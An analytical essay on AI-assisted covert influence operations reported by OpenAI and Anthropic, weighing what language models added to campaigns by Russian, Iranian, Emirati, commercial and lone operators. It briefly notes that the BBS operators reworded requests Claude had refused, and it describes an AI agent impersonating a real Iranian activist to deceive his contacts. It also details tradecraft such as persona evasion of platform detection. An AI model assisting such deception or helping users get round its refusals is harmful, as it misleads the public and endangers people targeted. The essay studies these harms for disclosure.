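OpenAI named the Russian operation Dark Clark. It targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Peru, Ecuador and other Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there and sometimes to influence domestic politics. Its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators ran the centre through an invented person called Mia Clark, who hired, paid and directed the researchers. OpenAI believes that the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian.

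The centre published more than 60 articles. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of this was original research by the employees rather than AI-generated text. The operators could have used ChatGPT to generate 60 articles for a few dollars, but they paid salaries instead. They were probably paying for more than text, since employees have real names and careers, live in the region, and can meet people there. The operators may also just have been used to hiring researchers.

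The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk reports that the exceptions included scripts for recordings and forged documents made to look like leaks. Some of this material appeared online, and at least some of the operation's false claims drew responses from fact-checkers and denials from officials. The denials show that officials thought the claims worth answering, but not how many people believed them.

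### The Lima schools and the Category Five rating

In one of their reports, the operators described a hoax from May 2026. They had emailed schools from a fake address that seemed to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima, Peru. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators said some schools complied and sent back photographs. They claimed to have then placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America. OpenAI found matching stories in both countries, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

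OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny. A Five requires a celebrity or politician to amplify the content, so the Polish politician's reaction is the most likely reason for the rating. If so, the rating rests on one story out of many. It also doesn't measure how many people in Peru or Poland read that story.

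If the photographs are genuine, the hoax also changed what some schools did, which is a more direct effect than most takedown reports can document. But the operators used the schools to produce a news story, and the schools were not their intended audience. The only evidence that the schools complied comes from the operators, who OpenAI found also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

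A language model could have written the email to the schools in seconds, but anyone who knew formal Spanish could have written it too. The schools that complied did so because the instruction seemed to come from the authority above them. To turn the events into news, the operators also needed to know which newspapers might run the story and why it would interest Polish readers.

Dark Clark may be part of Politology, the organisation that Anthropic linked to the Russian operator at Radio Lengo Songo. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind Dark Clark and those activities. The claims are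 weak evidence because the operators also took credit for other people's work.

Russia's foreign intelligence service has taken over Politology, according to leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in February 2026. Lautman writes that the investigation identified more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists, paid local media to publish stories and worked with politicians. Other investigators found invoices for Politology's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude but did not link those accounts to Dark Clark. If Dark Clark belongs to Politology, it could draw on paid staff and local contacts, which a chatbot subscription does not provide.

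### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to offer online publications articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Persian and used it to improve long English articles, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the invented journalists posed as Westerners and that more articles appeared after the war began in 2026.

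The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got relatively few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Access to AI can't explain the difference, because the operators used the same company's models for both. But the channels differed, as the articles appeared in outlets that already had readers, while the comments had no existing audience.

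The comparison has several weaknesses. The operators probably put more effort into each article than into each comment, and the Persian comments were meant for different readers. The count of nearly 100 articles includes republished copies, so the operators wrote fewer. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but an article may reach only a small fraction of them.

Part of the gap also comes from how the scale works. Uncritical coverage in mainstream media moves an operation from Category Three to Category Four. OpenAI rated a hoax about a Russian troll Category Three because mainstream media had not amplified it, although posts about the original tweet spread at least a thousand times further than the tweet itself. An article with 500 readers can therefore rate higher than a post with 500,000 views. Reader numbers for the articles would be better evidence than the ratings.

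Some of the articles may not have needed an editor's approval. NPR found that one of the invented journalists had posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a well-known American political site. Posts there carry the site's name, but Daily Kos told NPR that the section is separate from its staff reports, and the site says that staff do not review posts before publication. NPR also named the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, among those that had published the articles.

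Nearly 100 articles in about 15 months is six or seven a month, or less than one for each invented journalist. One good English writer could have produced that many part-time, so the operators probably lacked convincing English rather than the capacity to write enough articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic", so that legitimate outlets published it.

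Of these cases, this one is the best evidence that better text can increase reach. The most common price on the vendor's list that Recorded Future obtained was $600 per placement, so 100 placements would have cost $60,000. A persona whose pitches editors accept gets placements for free, so a model that makes the pitches acceptable saves money the operation would otherwise have spent on distribution. But the next best alternative to the model was probably a freelance editor, who would have cost much less than $60,000, so the uplift is only the model's improvement over that editor's work.

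It is unclear whether the Iranian state ordered the articles. OpenAI thinks the activity looked like the work of a commercial actor running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the actor.

### An invented scholar in African news

OpenAI's February 2026 report described a similar operation in Africa, called No Bell. The operation's expert was Manuel Godsin, a fictitious scholar. According to the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, the operator used a ChatGPT account mainly to generate social media posts and long commentaries on African geopolitics in Godsin's name. The model therefore wrote much more of the public material than it did for Dark Clark.

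Fake think-tank websites and Facebook pages posing as local news outlets then spread the articles. Meta traced the network to Russia and removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 pages. These pages can't have added many readers if they were all as small as the four described earlier. But some of the articles appeared on MSN, Microsoft's news portal, as credible expert analysis. Readers there would have seen a familiar brand and an academic author, with no sign of the fake websites.

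The operator could hardly have supplied so much commentary without either a model or a paid writer. In 2019, the more expensive of Recorded Future's vendors charged $45 per 1,000 characters, so a 6,000-character commentary would cost $270. Saving that amount by using a model would be significant for one person but not for a government. The model also can't have got the articles onto MSN, because anyone can generate a commentary and very few of these reach a large news portal.

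### A think tank made of copied articles

The International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted it. The institute's website dates from February 2025 and by July 2026 claimed a long list of experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. It also published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably and hostile reports on France, Germany and the European Union.

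OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong author's name. The site credited a report on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. One of the report's real authors is Kate Hooper, so the operators may have confused the two names. Researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

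The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models. Copying a real academic article is easy and yields better scholarship than most generated text, so a model would have added little. It could have helped with the institute's own reports, some of which seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One of them called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. A current language model would have avoided this mistake. The operators had ChatGPT and had told it to hide any sign that they were Russian, but they evidently did not use it to check the website.

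The campaign used ChatGPT to promote the institute. ChatGPT wrote posts about the institute's articles for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to real Substack users that typically asked them to follow the institute. Most of the social media posts had few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. A dozen associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT made their logos and wrote German posts for at least one of them, but nobody has shown how the channels acquired their followers. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

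A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If they were working for the operation, conference organisers could meet its representatives in person, which the website alone did not allow.

### One Emirati operator with about 300 accounts

Anthropic found a much smaller team in an operation directed by the United Arab Emirates. One operator ran about 300 accounts, used an identity copied from an NGO and ghost-wrote testimony for the United Nations. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three but could not confirm that anyone had delivered the testimony.

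Verifying the 300 accounts would have cost about $30, at the Cambridge index's average of about 10 cents per account on X or Instagram. Keeping them active takes more work. If each account published one post a day, the operator would need 300 posts daily, which is a shift and a half of writing at the pace Cyber Front Z demanded. A model can write those posts in minutes, so it could plausibly replace one or two full-time workers. That would be a large relative gain for one person but a small saving for the Emirati government, which could easily have hired the workers. Having fewer employees would also mean fewer people who could reveal the operation.

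The testimony could have had much more influence than the accounts. Diplomats and journalists might have treated it as evidence from civil society, and other documents might have cited it. But a witness needs an invitation or an accredited organisation to deliver testimony to a UN body, and a model can't provide either.

### How borrowed credibility works

Most readers can't check a claim about Ukraine or Iran themselves, so they judge it partly by who is making it. An operation exploits this by attributing its claim to a newspaper, professor or government office that the audience already trusts. Even appearing next to a trusted name may help. In 2025 OpenAI described a Russian operation that promoted its own brand, Newstop Africa, in articles listing it alongside legitimate news outlets.

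A real professor whose name is used without permission has a record that anyone can look up, but may discover the fraud and complain, as the researchers on the Burke Institute's website did. An invented expert such as Manuel Godsin can't complain, but no colleague remembers working with him. Dark Clark avoided both problems by employing real people who had agreed to work for the centre. Their salaries cost more than inventing a persona, and any of them might have found out who was paying.

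The number of readers an operation gets from pitching articles is roughly

readers = n × a × r

where n is the number of pitches, a is the share that editors accept and r is the average number of readers per article. A model can raise n because pitches become cheap, and it can raise a if editors had been turning pitches down for their poor English. It has little effect on r, which depends mostly on the outlet. As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator sends 50 pitches a month, editors accept 4% and each article has 5,000 readers. The operator gets two articles published and reaches 10,000 readers. If a model raises the number of pitches to 100 and the acceptance rate to 6%, the operator gets six articles and 30,000 readers.

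If the same operator's fake accounts post 500 comments a month with an average of two views each, tripling the number of comments adds only 2,000 views, compared with 20,000 readers for the articles. More text does little for the comments because they lack an audience. Text can limit the articles' reach, because an editor who controls access to a large audience decides whether to publish them partly based on the text.

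This advantage may not last. If many people use models to write pitches, editors will receive far more competent ones than they can publish and will have to choose in other ways. They might ask for a phone call or prefer writers whom a colleague has met. Synthetic voices and video can get past some of these checks, but real local employees can pass them more easily, so widespread use of models would eventually favour operators who can afford staff.

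### Old methods with easier paperwork

OpenAI concluded that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI had made some of the work easier. Operations described earlier used much the same methods before they had language models, which supports the first conclusion.

| Method in 2026 | Earlier operation that did something similar |
|---|---|
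| Dark Clark employed researchers who did not know whom they worked for | The Internet Research Agency's American desk spent $80,000 on activists who did not know where the money came from |
| Dark Clark forged leaked documents | Secondary Infektion posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums |
| Dark Clark tricked schools into holding events and publicised them | Indian Chronicles staged an event that led Pakistan to summon the Swiss ambassador |
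| The Burke Institute filled its website with copied articles | PeaceData copied articles from real outlets |

Dark Clark also did no better on the scale than the best operations of the previous period. Indian Chronicles reached Category Six and Secondary Infektion reached Category Five.

OpenAI's own record supports the same conclusion. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI did not solve an operation's main problem, which was getting content to people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). Models improved greatly over the next two and a half years, but the operation that finally reached Category Five used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior.

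OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations and says that those which get content into real media tend to reach further than those which rely on fake accounts. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the same pattern among the campaigns that the Russian and Iranian operators described. If OpenAI judged reach by Breakout ratings, the pattern is partly circular, because media coverage raises the rating by definition. The pattern may also reflect differences in resources, since operators with more staff and better contacts are more likely to try to place articles. However, Bogus Bylines showed the pattern within a single operation, where differences between operators can't explain it.

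The second half of OpenAI's judgement, about easier workflows, is harder to test. An operation could use the same methods with half the staff, and OpenAI has no figures for how many people Dark Clark would have needed without ChatGPT. The operators may also have written their public content with other models, which OpenAI can't monitor. OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe its product's part in these operations as small, but the researchers' salaries and the copied articles at the Burke Institute are evidence that the part was small.

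The judgement fits Dark Clark and the Burke Institute better than the other operations. Godsin's commentaries, the Iranian pitches and the Emirati operator's accounts all depended on very few people producing large amounts of fluent text. Invented bylines are also an old method, but they used to require someone who could write well in the editor's language. With a model, a team without such a writer can attempt the method, and might not have tried otherwise.

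Easier paperwork can even harm an operation. Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to write reports that exaggerated their success. If their superior believed the reports, the state may have kept funding campaigns that did not work, which would benefit the operators at the state's expense.

Using a monitored model also put the fronts at risk. OpenAI's investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and exposed the whole Burke Institute, about 18 months after its website was registered. Musser's estimate of about $7 per ban applies to disposable accounts. A front organisation that has spent a year and a half acquiring experts, articles and a name loses far more when exposed. The Burke Institute had gained only some promotional posts that few people saw, so ChatGPT probably left it worse off than if its operators had written the posts themselves.

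## Firms that sell influence operations

An influence-for-hire firm has to convince its customers that its work is worth paying for, much as Dark Clark's operators had to convince a superior that theirs deserved funding. The firm can make money without changing anybody's mind, so a generative model can help its business a lot while doing almost nothing for the campaign.

### How a firm makes money

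Firms can easily report counts of posts, articles, active accounts and views. A client can check that the posts exist, but can rarely tell whether they had any effect, because that requires knowing how the public would have behaved without them. A campaign manager who hires a firm has much less data than Eady and colleagues had on the Internet Research Agency's posts, and will probably have to rely on the firm's own report.

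Suppose a client pays a firm $10,000 for a month of posts. The firm spends $4,000 on writing and $4,000 on accounts and management, and keeps $2,000 as profit. If a model cuts the writing cost by 70%, the firm's profit rises 2.4 times, to $4,800. The client gets the same number of posts from the same accounts, and the public sees no difference. In the terms used earlier, B2 equals B1, so the uplift in public behaviour is zero.

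The extra profit may not last. If competitors adopt the same model, they can offer the month of posts for $7,200 and still make $2,000. The saving then passes to the client, who can buy 39% more posts for the original $10,000. A firm keeps more of the gain if competitors can't easily copy its use of the model.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large market in China, where many competing vendors monitor and steer online discussion for thousands of government offices. A 2016 directive made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to "public opinion incidents", and officials who let one get out of control can damage their careers. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus now buy these services. An official who hires online commenters probably benefits even if they persuade nobody, because the official can show superiors that the office responded.

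Labour is still a main cost for these firms. Beijing Wisdom Star sells a "smart" commenting system whose three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Customers would have little use for these features if software wrote and posted the comments. Ohlberg expects models to help Chinese firms most with work abroad, where they have trouble finding staff with good enough language skills.

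### From writing posts to running accounts

STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm, ran one of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024. It used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, which it posted on Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites. Most of the articles and comments were about the war in Gaza, but the firm had also just started commenting on India's general election. It could switch to an unrelated campaign quickly because the same accounts and models worked for both.

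Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to help run over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote the personas' comments in the appropriate languages and decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on the client's political aims. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the results.

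These decisions alone take about 14 hours a day, nearly two full-time jobs, if each of 100 personas considers 50 posts a day and a person needs ten seconds to judge each one. A model that also runs the accounts therefore saves a larger share of the budget than one that only writes. Suppose writing makes up 20% of a firm's costs, and writing and account management together make up 50%. By the budget formula given earlier, a model that saves 70% of the writing costs lets the firm increase its volume by 16% on the same budget, while one that saves 70% of both costs lets it increase its volume by 54%.

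The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This figure counts the accounts they approached, and some of those people may never have noticed. None of the content went viral, but the operator aimed instead to promote moderate political views over a long period. Low view counts are therefore weaker evidence of failure than they would be for an operation that wanted a viral story. A client would find slow persuasion even harder to verify.

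### Seventy news sites from one advertising agency

Anthropic traced about 70 sham news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The domains were all registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Claude wrote original articles for the sites and rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant for each audience, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. Every prompt specified the same format, including an exact length and three or four internal links, to help the sites rise in search rankings. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the posts.

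The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. At the prices Recorded Future's vendors charged for short articles, the writing would have cost about $134,000 to $401,000. LKM probably saved much less, because those are prices to clients rather than wages, and because it could have copied articles instead, as DCWeekly did before it adopted a model. But copying and machine translation would not have produced two opposite versions of one story, so the model's main advantage was probably that it could slant articles.

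The network had thousands of articles and hundreds of commenting accounts, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it rated the operation Category Two. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. But the network probably had at least four months to find readers, since its sites date from mid-2025 and the report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards.

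Anthropic says the network changed sides to suit its customers, but it is unclear who they were. The best clue is 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which usually supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts also had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work.

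The Congolese articles made up less than 4% of the total. The rest may have been for other clients, or filler that made the sites look like real newsrooms. LKM may also have been building up the sites so it could sell space on them later, in which case it could have produced most of the articles before it had a buyer.

An agency can get more out of a network of websites than a state with one message to spread. Once the sites exist, the agency can use them for a mining company one month and a political party the next, and a model can produce articles in whatever language the new client needs. The agency still has to find readers for each site.

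### A platform for Malaysian elections

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to an election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia, according to Anthropic. The operators described the platform in their own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and regularly renewed their cookies and IP addresses.

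Users of the dashboard could set the number of artificial views for each target. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account but did not identify a client. At the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid for fake views on X, a million would cost about €64. The dashboard then displayed the views it had generated, so a client could see that the firm had delivered the views it sold even if no Malaysian voter had seen the posts.

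The operators also fed census data, election results and millions of voter records into Claude to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. A model can write a different message for each constituency at almost no cost. But a fake account on X has no particular way to reach the voters of one constituency, and Anthropic does not report that the messages reached their intended voters. A party with local volunteers, phone numbers or an advertising budget could do much more with the same profiles.

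The rest of the platform was also better at producing material than at distributing it. The operators had Claude rewrite Malaysian news several times for Malaysia Pulse, a sham news site registered in May 2026. The site also republished Russian and Chinese state media as independent local reporting. A linked YouTube channel had posted one video. The operators generated dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude refused some of these requests, and the operators reworded them to get closer to what they wanted. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no sign that the material had spread into real communities.

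BBS probably gained most from having a model write its software. Verifying 1,000 accounts would have cost only about $100 at the Cambridge index's average price for X. The programming would have cost much more, though a firm could also have bought existing bot software. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long the platform would have taken to build without Claude, so we can't quantify the gain.

BBS had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The regulator is now investigating the operation. On 23 November 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that the investigation had made no progress because the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic to respond (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). She had given the same answer on 11 November. More than two months after Anthropic named the seller,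 the public still didn't know who, if anyone, had bought the service, and this anonymity is part of what clients pay for when they hire a firm.

### The leaked GoLaxy documents

GoLaxy, a Beijing company, claimed to have a more advanced system than LKM or BBS. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed leaked company documents, which run to 399 pages according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy publicly sells data analysis, but according to a *New York Times* report in the AI Incident Database, it claims in the documents that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and precisely target individual internet users.

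Outside researchers have confirmed more about GoLaxy as a company than about its campaigns. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, but there is no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. The Record puts its staff at nearly 1,000, and The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) cites a valuation of $44.2 million from August 2022. GoLaxy is therefore a substantial business, and it had reasons to impress officials and investors.

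Accounts of what GoLaxy did are less certain. Defense One reports that the firm has launched campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, while Vanderbilt University (2025) writes that it "apparently deployed" them. According to Ohlberg, researchers found that the fake accounts in the company's files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. In discussing the leaked GoLaxy documents, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy wrote that they had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated, large-scale AI campaign. They took the leak as evidence of what such firms want to build.

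Investigators could miss GoLaxy's work. The company designed its personas to imitate ordinary users because Western platforms had become good at detecting bulk automation. Each persona posts from a single device with a stable IP address and keeps to one time zone. This also makes the operation harder to expand, because the firm has to give every persona a believable device and connection, even though a model can write for a thousand personas as easily as for ten.

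The documents also describe difficulty creating fake personas on Facebook and a shortage of money. These admissions are more credible than the claims about GoPro because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, although it may have mentioned the shortage partly to ask for more money. Like Rybar's sales proposals, the claims about GoPro show what the seller wanted to offer, and the admissions suggest that it could not yet deliver all of it.

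### What holds consultants back

Many people who sell political persuasion work under their own names and can lose clients or go to prison if someone exposes them. For *Generative Propaganda* (which shares its title with Wack and colleagues' work on DCWeekly), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In both places they spoke to people who counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers and officials, and in India they also interviewed consultants, influencers and advertisers who create political content.

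Interviewees had expected many deepfakes, meaning undisclosed AI forgeries that attack a candidate, but saw relatively few. The Indian creators mostly made flattering or mocking images that were obviously artificial. One consultant said his team deliberately made a picture more cartoonish because viewers who agreed with the message did not care whether it was real. Daepp and colleagues concluded that legal risk, reputation and social context (a forgery has to fit what people already find plausible) limited deepfakes more than cost or quality did.

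Several interviewees described these limits from experience. An influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. The founder of an AI company stopped making deepfakes for a time after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal, even though political clients had just begun to approach him. The head of a marketing firm said he would get no more work if others in his small industry caught him doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers also saw fewer voice clones from one company's software after the company introduced a fee of about $1 a month. A fee that small would hardly deter a political campaign, but paying it linked users to their real identities. The drop may also have come partly from people who didn't bother to enter a card number.

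This evidence may be unreliable because people who forge videos in secret are unlikely to tell researchers about it, and those who did talk had an interest in appearing responsible. The interviews also date from 2023 and 2024, when good forgeries were harder to make. The conclusion is stronger for deepfakes of politicians than for the sale of fake comments, which is much harder to trace to a person.

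The Indian interviewees said that operators paid people to post because labour was cheap, and used ChatGPT to vary the wording so that a trending hashtag would not look paid for. The model replaced very little labour, but it helped the operators avoid detection. It also allowed a North Indian consultant to work in any part of the country, because local staff could use it to translate their reports into rough but readable English.

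Daepp and colleagues disagree with Simon, Altay and Mercier about distribution. They found that campaigns could get around limits on distribution by hiring influencers, messaging voters directly, or paying content farms, which build audiences and rent them out. This is good evidence that clients can buy distribution, but distribution could still be the bottleneck, because a client who pays for an audience has less money for everything else. The audience's owners are most likely to profit from that payment, and they had the audience before they used an AI model.

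Buyers in this market also receive poor service. One interviewee hired an operation to comment on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had posted for the party she opposed. She could see this in their old posts, but a seller can usually delete those before the sale. A model could help a seller build a more consistent history for each account, which would make the service look better to clients whether or not it persuaded anyone else.

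Legal and reputational limits probably affect foreign firms less, because a prosecutor in Kuala Lumpur would have trouble reaching a company in Istanbul and fake accounts have no reputation to protect. But the firms still have their own reputations to consider. Anthropic says two of its cases involved working advertising or marketing firms that also ran influence operations. Such a firm may lose its legitimate customers once a takedown report names it, which could cost far more than replacing the banned accounts.

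### Whether clients still need a firm

A client who can use the same model as a firm may prefer to do the work itself. Let w be the cost of writing a campaign, K the cost of setting up accounts and software, and B the expected cost to the client of being caught running the campaign directly. A firm that serves N clients can divide K among them, and it adds a profit margin m. If hiring the firm removes the risk of blame, the two options cost

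in-house: w + K + B

hired firm: w + K/N + m

Hiring the firm is cheaper when K(1 − 1/N) + B is greater than m. The writing cost w appears in both options and cancels out, so cheaper text alone does not change the choice if the client and the firm can use a model equally well. It does change the choice for a client that used to hire the firm because none of its own staff could write in the right language.

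Cheaper programming is a bigger threat to firms. Suppose K is $20,000, the firm has ten clients, its margin is $8,000 and the client puts the cost of exposure at $10,000. Hiring the firm saves the client $20,000 compared with running the campaign itself. If a coding model reduces K to $2,000, hiring saves only $3,800, and a client who does not care about exposure would save $6,200 by running the campaign itself. BBS used Claude to build a platform that it could sell, but a political party with one good programmer could now try to build something similar.

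So far there is more evidence of clients hiring firms than of clients replacing them, though takedown reports can't measure the size of the market. Ohlberg found that authorities in even small Chinese cities with few foreign connections increasingly want their service providers to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts there. Somebody also hired a contractor in Pakistan for the Argentinian campaign, although others involved were using ChatGPT themselves. Some of the Chinese demand may come from official procurement habits that private clients would not share.

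Firms that sell only text have the most to lose. In 2019, forum vendors wrote short articles for clients, who can now generate similar text in seconds. The same vendors also sold placements, which should hold their value better because a client with a finished article still has to find an outlet that will publish it.

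## Small political groups and single operators

Anyone who can generate text in seconds can run a crude campaign without hiring a firm. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described one person in Bangladesh and another in Kenya who each mass-produced political content. It found no evidence that a government was behind either of them.

### Two people working alone

The Bangladeshi operator worked from the district of Gaibandha and supported the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since the uprising of July 2024. The operator used a program to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude. About 100 batches produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into narrated videos and scheduled them for YouTube well in advance. The operator also planned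 livestreams on Facebook and TikTok, aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy who would take the stories for real news.

One person could have written all of this text by hand. At a minute per headline and half an hour per story, 100 batches would take 175 hours, or about a month of full-time work. An audience that reads little also needs pictures and narration, which would have been harder to make alone. The model, image and speech tools together therefore replaced a small production team. The operator already spoke Bengali and knew which rumours would anger Awami League supporters.

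Avoiding detection took up some of the time saved. The operator went through 29 Claude accounts. If each replacement took between half an hour and two hours, as Musser assumed for a banned account, the 28 replacements would have taken 14 to 56 hours. An office can give this work to a junior employee, but someone working alone has to stop producing content to do it.

Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify all the channels that published them. It rated the operation Category Three because the videos appeared on several platforms, and found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. The three Iranian institutions, which had far more people and money, got the same rating. Anthropic gives no view counts for the Bangladeshi videos, so we can't tell from the rating how many people watched them.

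The Kenyan operator had Claude turn talking points into batches of 50 posts meant to look spontaneous. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, and one promotion included a link in every fifth post.

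The model saved about two to two and a half hours per batch of 50 posts, based on the pace Cyber Front Z demanded. The operator had decided on the political message before using Claude, which mainly added volume and a natural tone. Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message, and this operator seems to have had access to such influencers, a set of fake accounts and a marketing business.

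Anthropic rated the operation Category One and concluded that it had reached no real people. That conclusion may be too strong if the influencers had followers of their own, but there is no sign that the posts spread further. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. The operator had probably used both companies' models, and if so, losing access to either would have made little difference.

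### An exile movement that borrowed an activist's identity

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) is an exiled opposition movement with its own television, radio and social media outlets. Anthropic linked it to a group of Claude users, at least four of whom worked for those outlets. They shared an AI agent, a model that keeps instructions and memories between sessions and can work without a person directing each step.

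The group had the agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts once sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at the same time. The group also used the model to analyse about 52,000 archived messages and write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

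The MEK had Persian speakers who could have impersonated the activist without the model. One employee could have read the posts and messages in about 168 hours, at ten seconds per item. Imitating him convincingly with many people at once would have been harder, and the model probably helped most with this. But the deception depended on the trust the activist had built with his contacts, which the group took from him and the model could not have created.

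Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it spread its content through the movement's own outlets and accounts. That rating is almost no use for judging the private conversations, which were never meant to spread. Someone who believes they are talking to a trusted activist may reveal information or take a risk that no public post could persuade them to take, which in Iran could lead to arrest. The model made this unusually personal deception easier, but Anthropic does not report what came of the conversations, so we don't know whether they changed what anyone did.

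### A campaign for one defendant

The network that defended Konstantin Rudnev had a much narrower aim. Argentina arrested Rudnev, a Russian, in 2025 as the alleged leader of a cult. OpenAI traced the campaign to users very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. They translated articles about the case from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and wrote general news for Facebook pages that posed as local outlets. They also generated comments praising Rudnev or attacking the Argentinian courts.

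Most of the comments were replies to articles the operation had generated itself. OpenAI concluded that the campaign seemed designed to look popular rather than become popular. This could still be useful to a contractor who had to send daily progress reports, since the comments would make the articles appear to have readers.

OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina published some of the articles. One article defended Rudnev against *Rolling Stone Argentina*, which had called him an "extravagant guru". It appeared on several sites under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, the day after a Russian-speaking user edited it with ChatGPT.

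OpenAI could not establish why the sites accepted the articles. If the campaign paid the sites, the model saved it only a translator's fee, which was probably small compared with the price of placement. If editors accepted the articles on merit, fluent Argentinian Spanish may have got them published, just as fluent English probably got the Iranian operators' invented journalists published. Either way, the campaign already had a paid contractor and collaborators in several countries, which most small groups lack.

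A defendant's supporters might also need only a few readers if they include local reporters or court officials. There is no evidence that the articles affected the case.

### The Biden robocall

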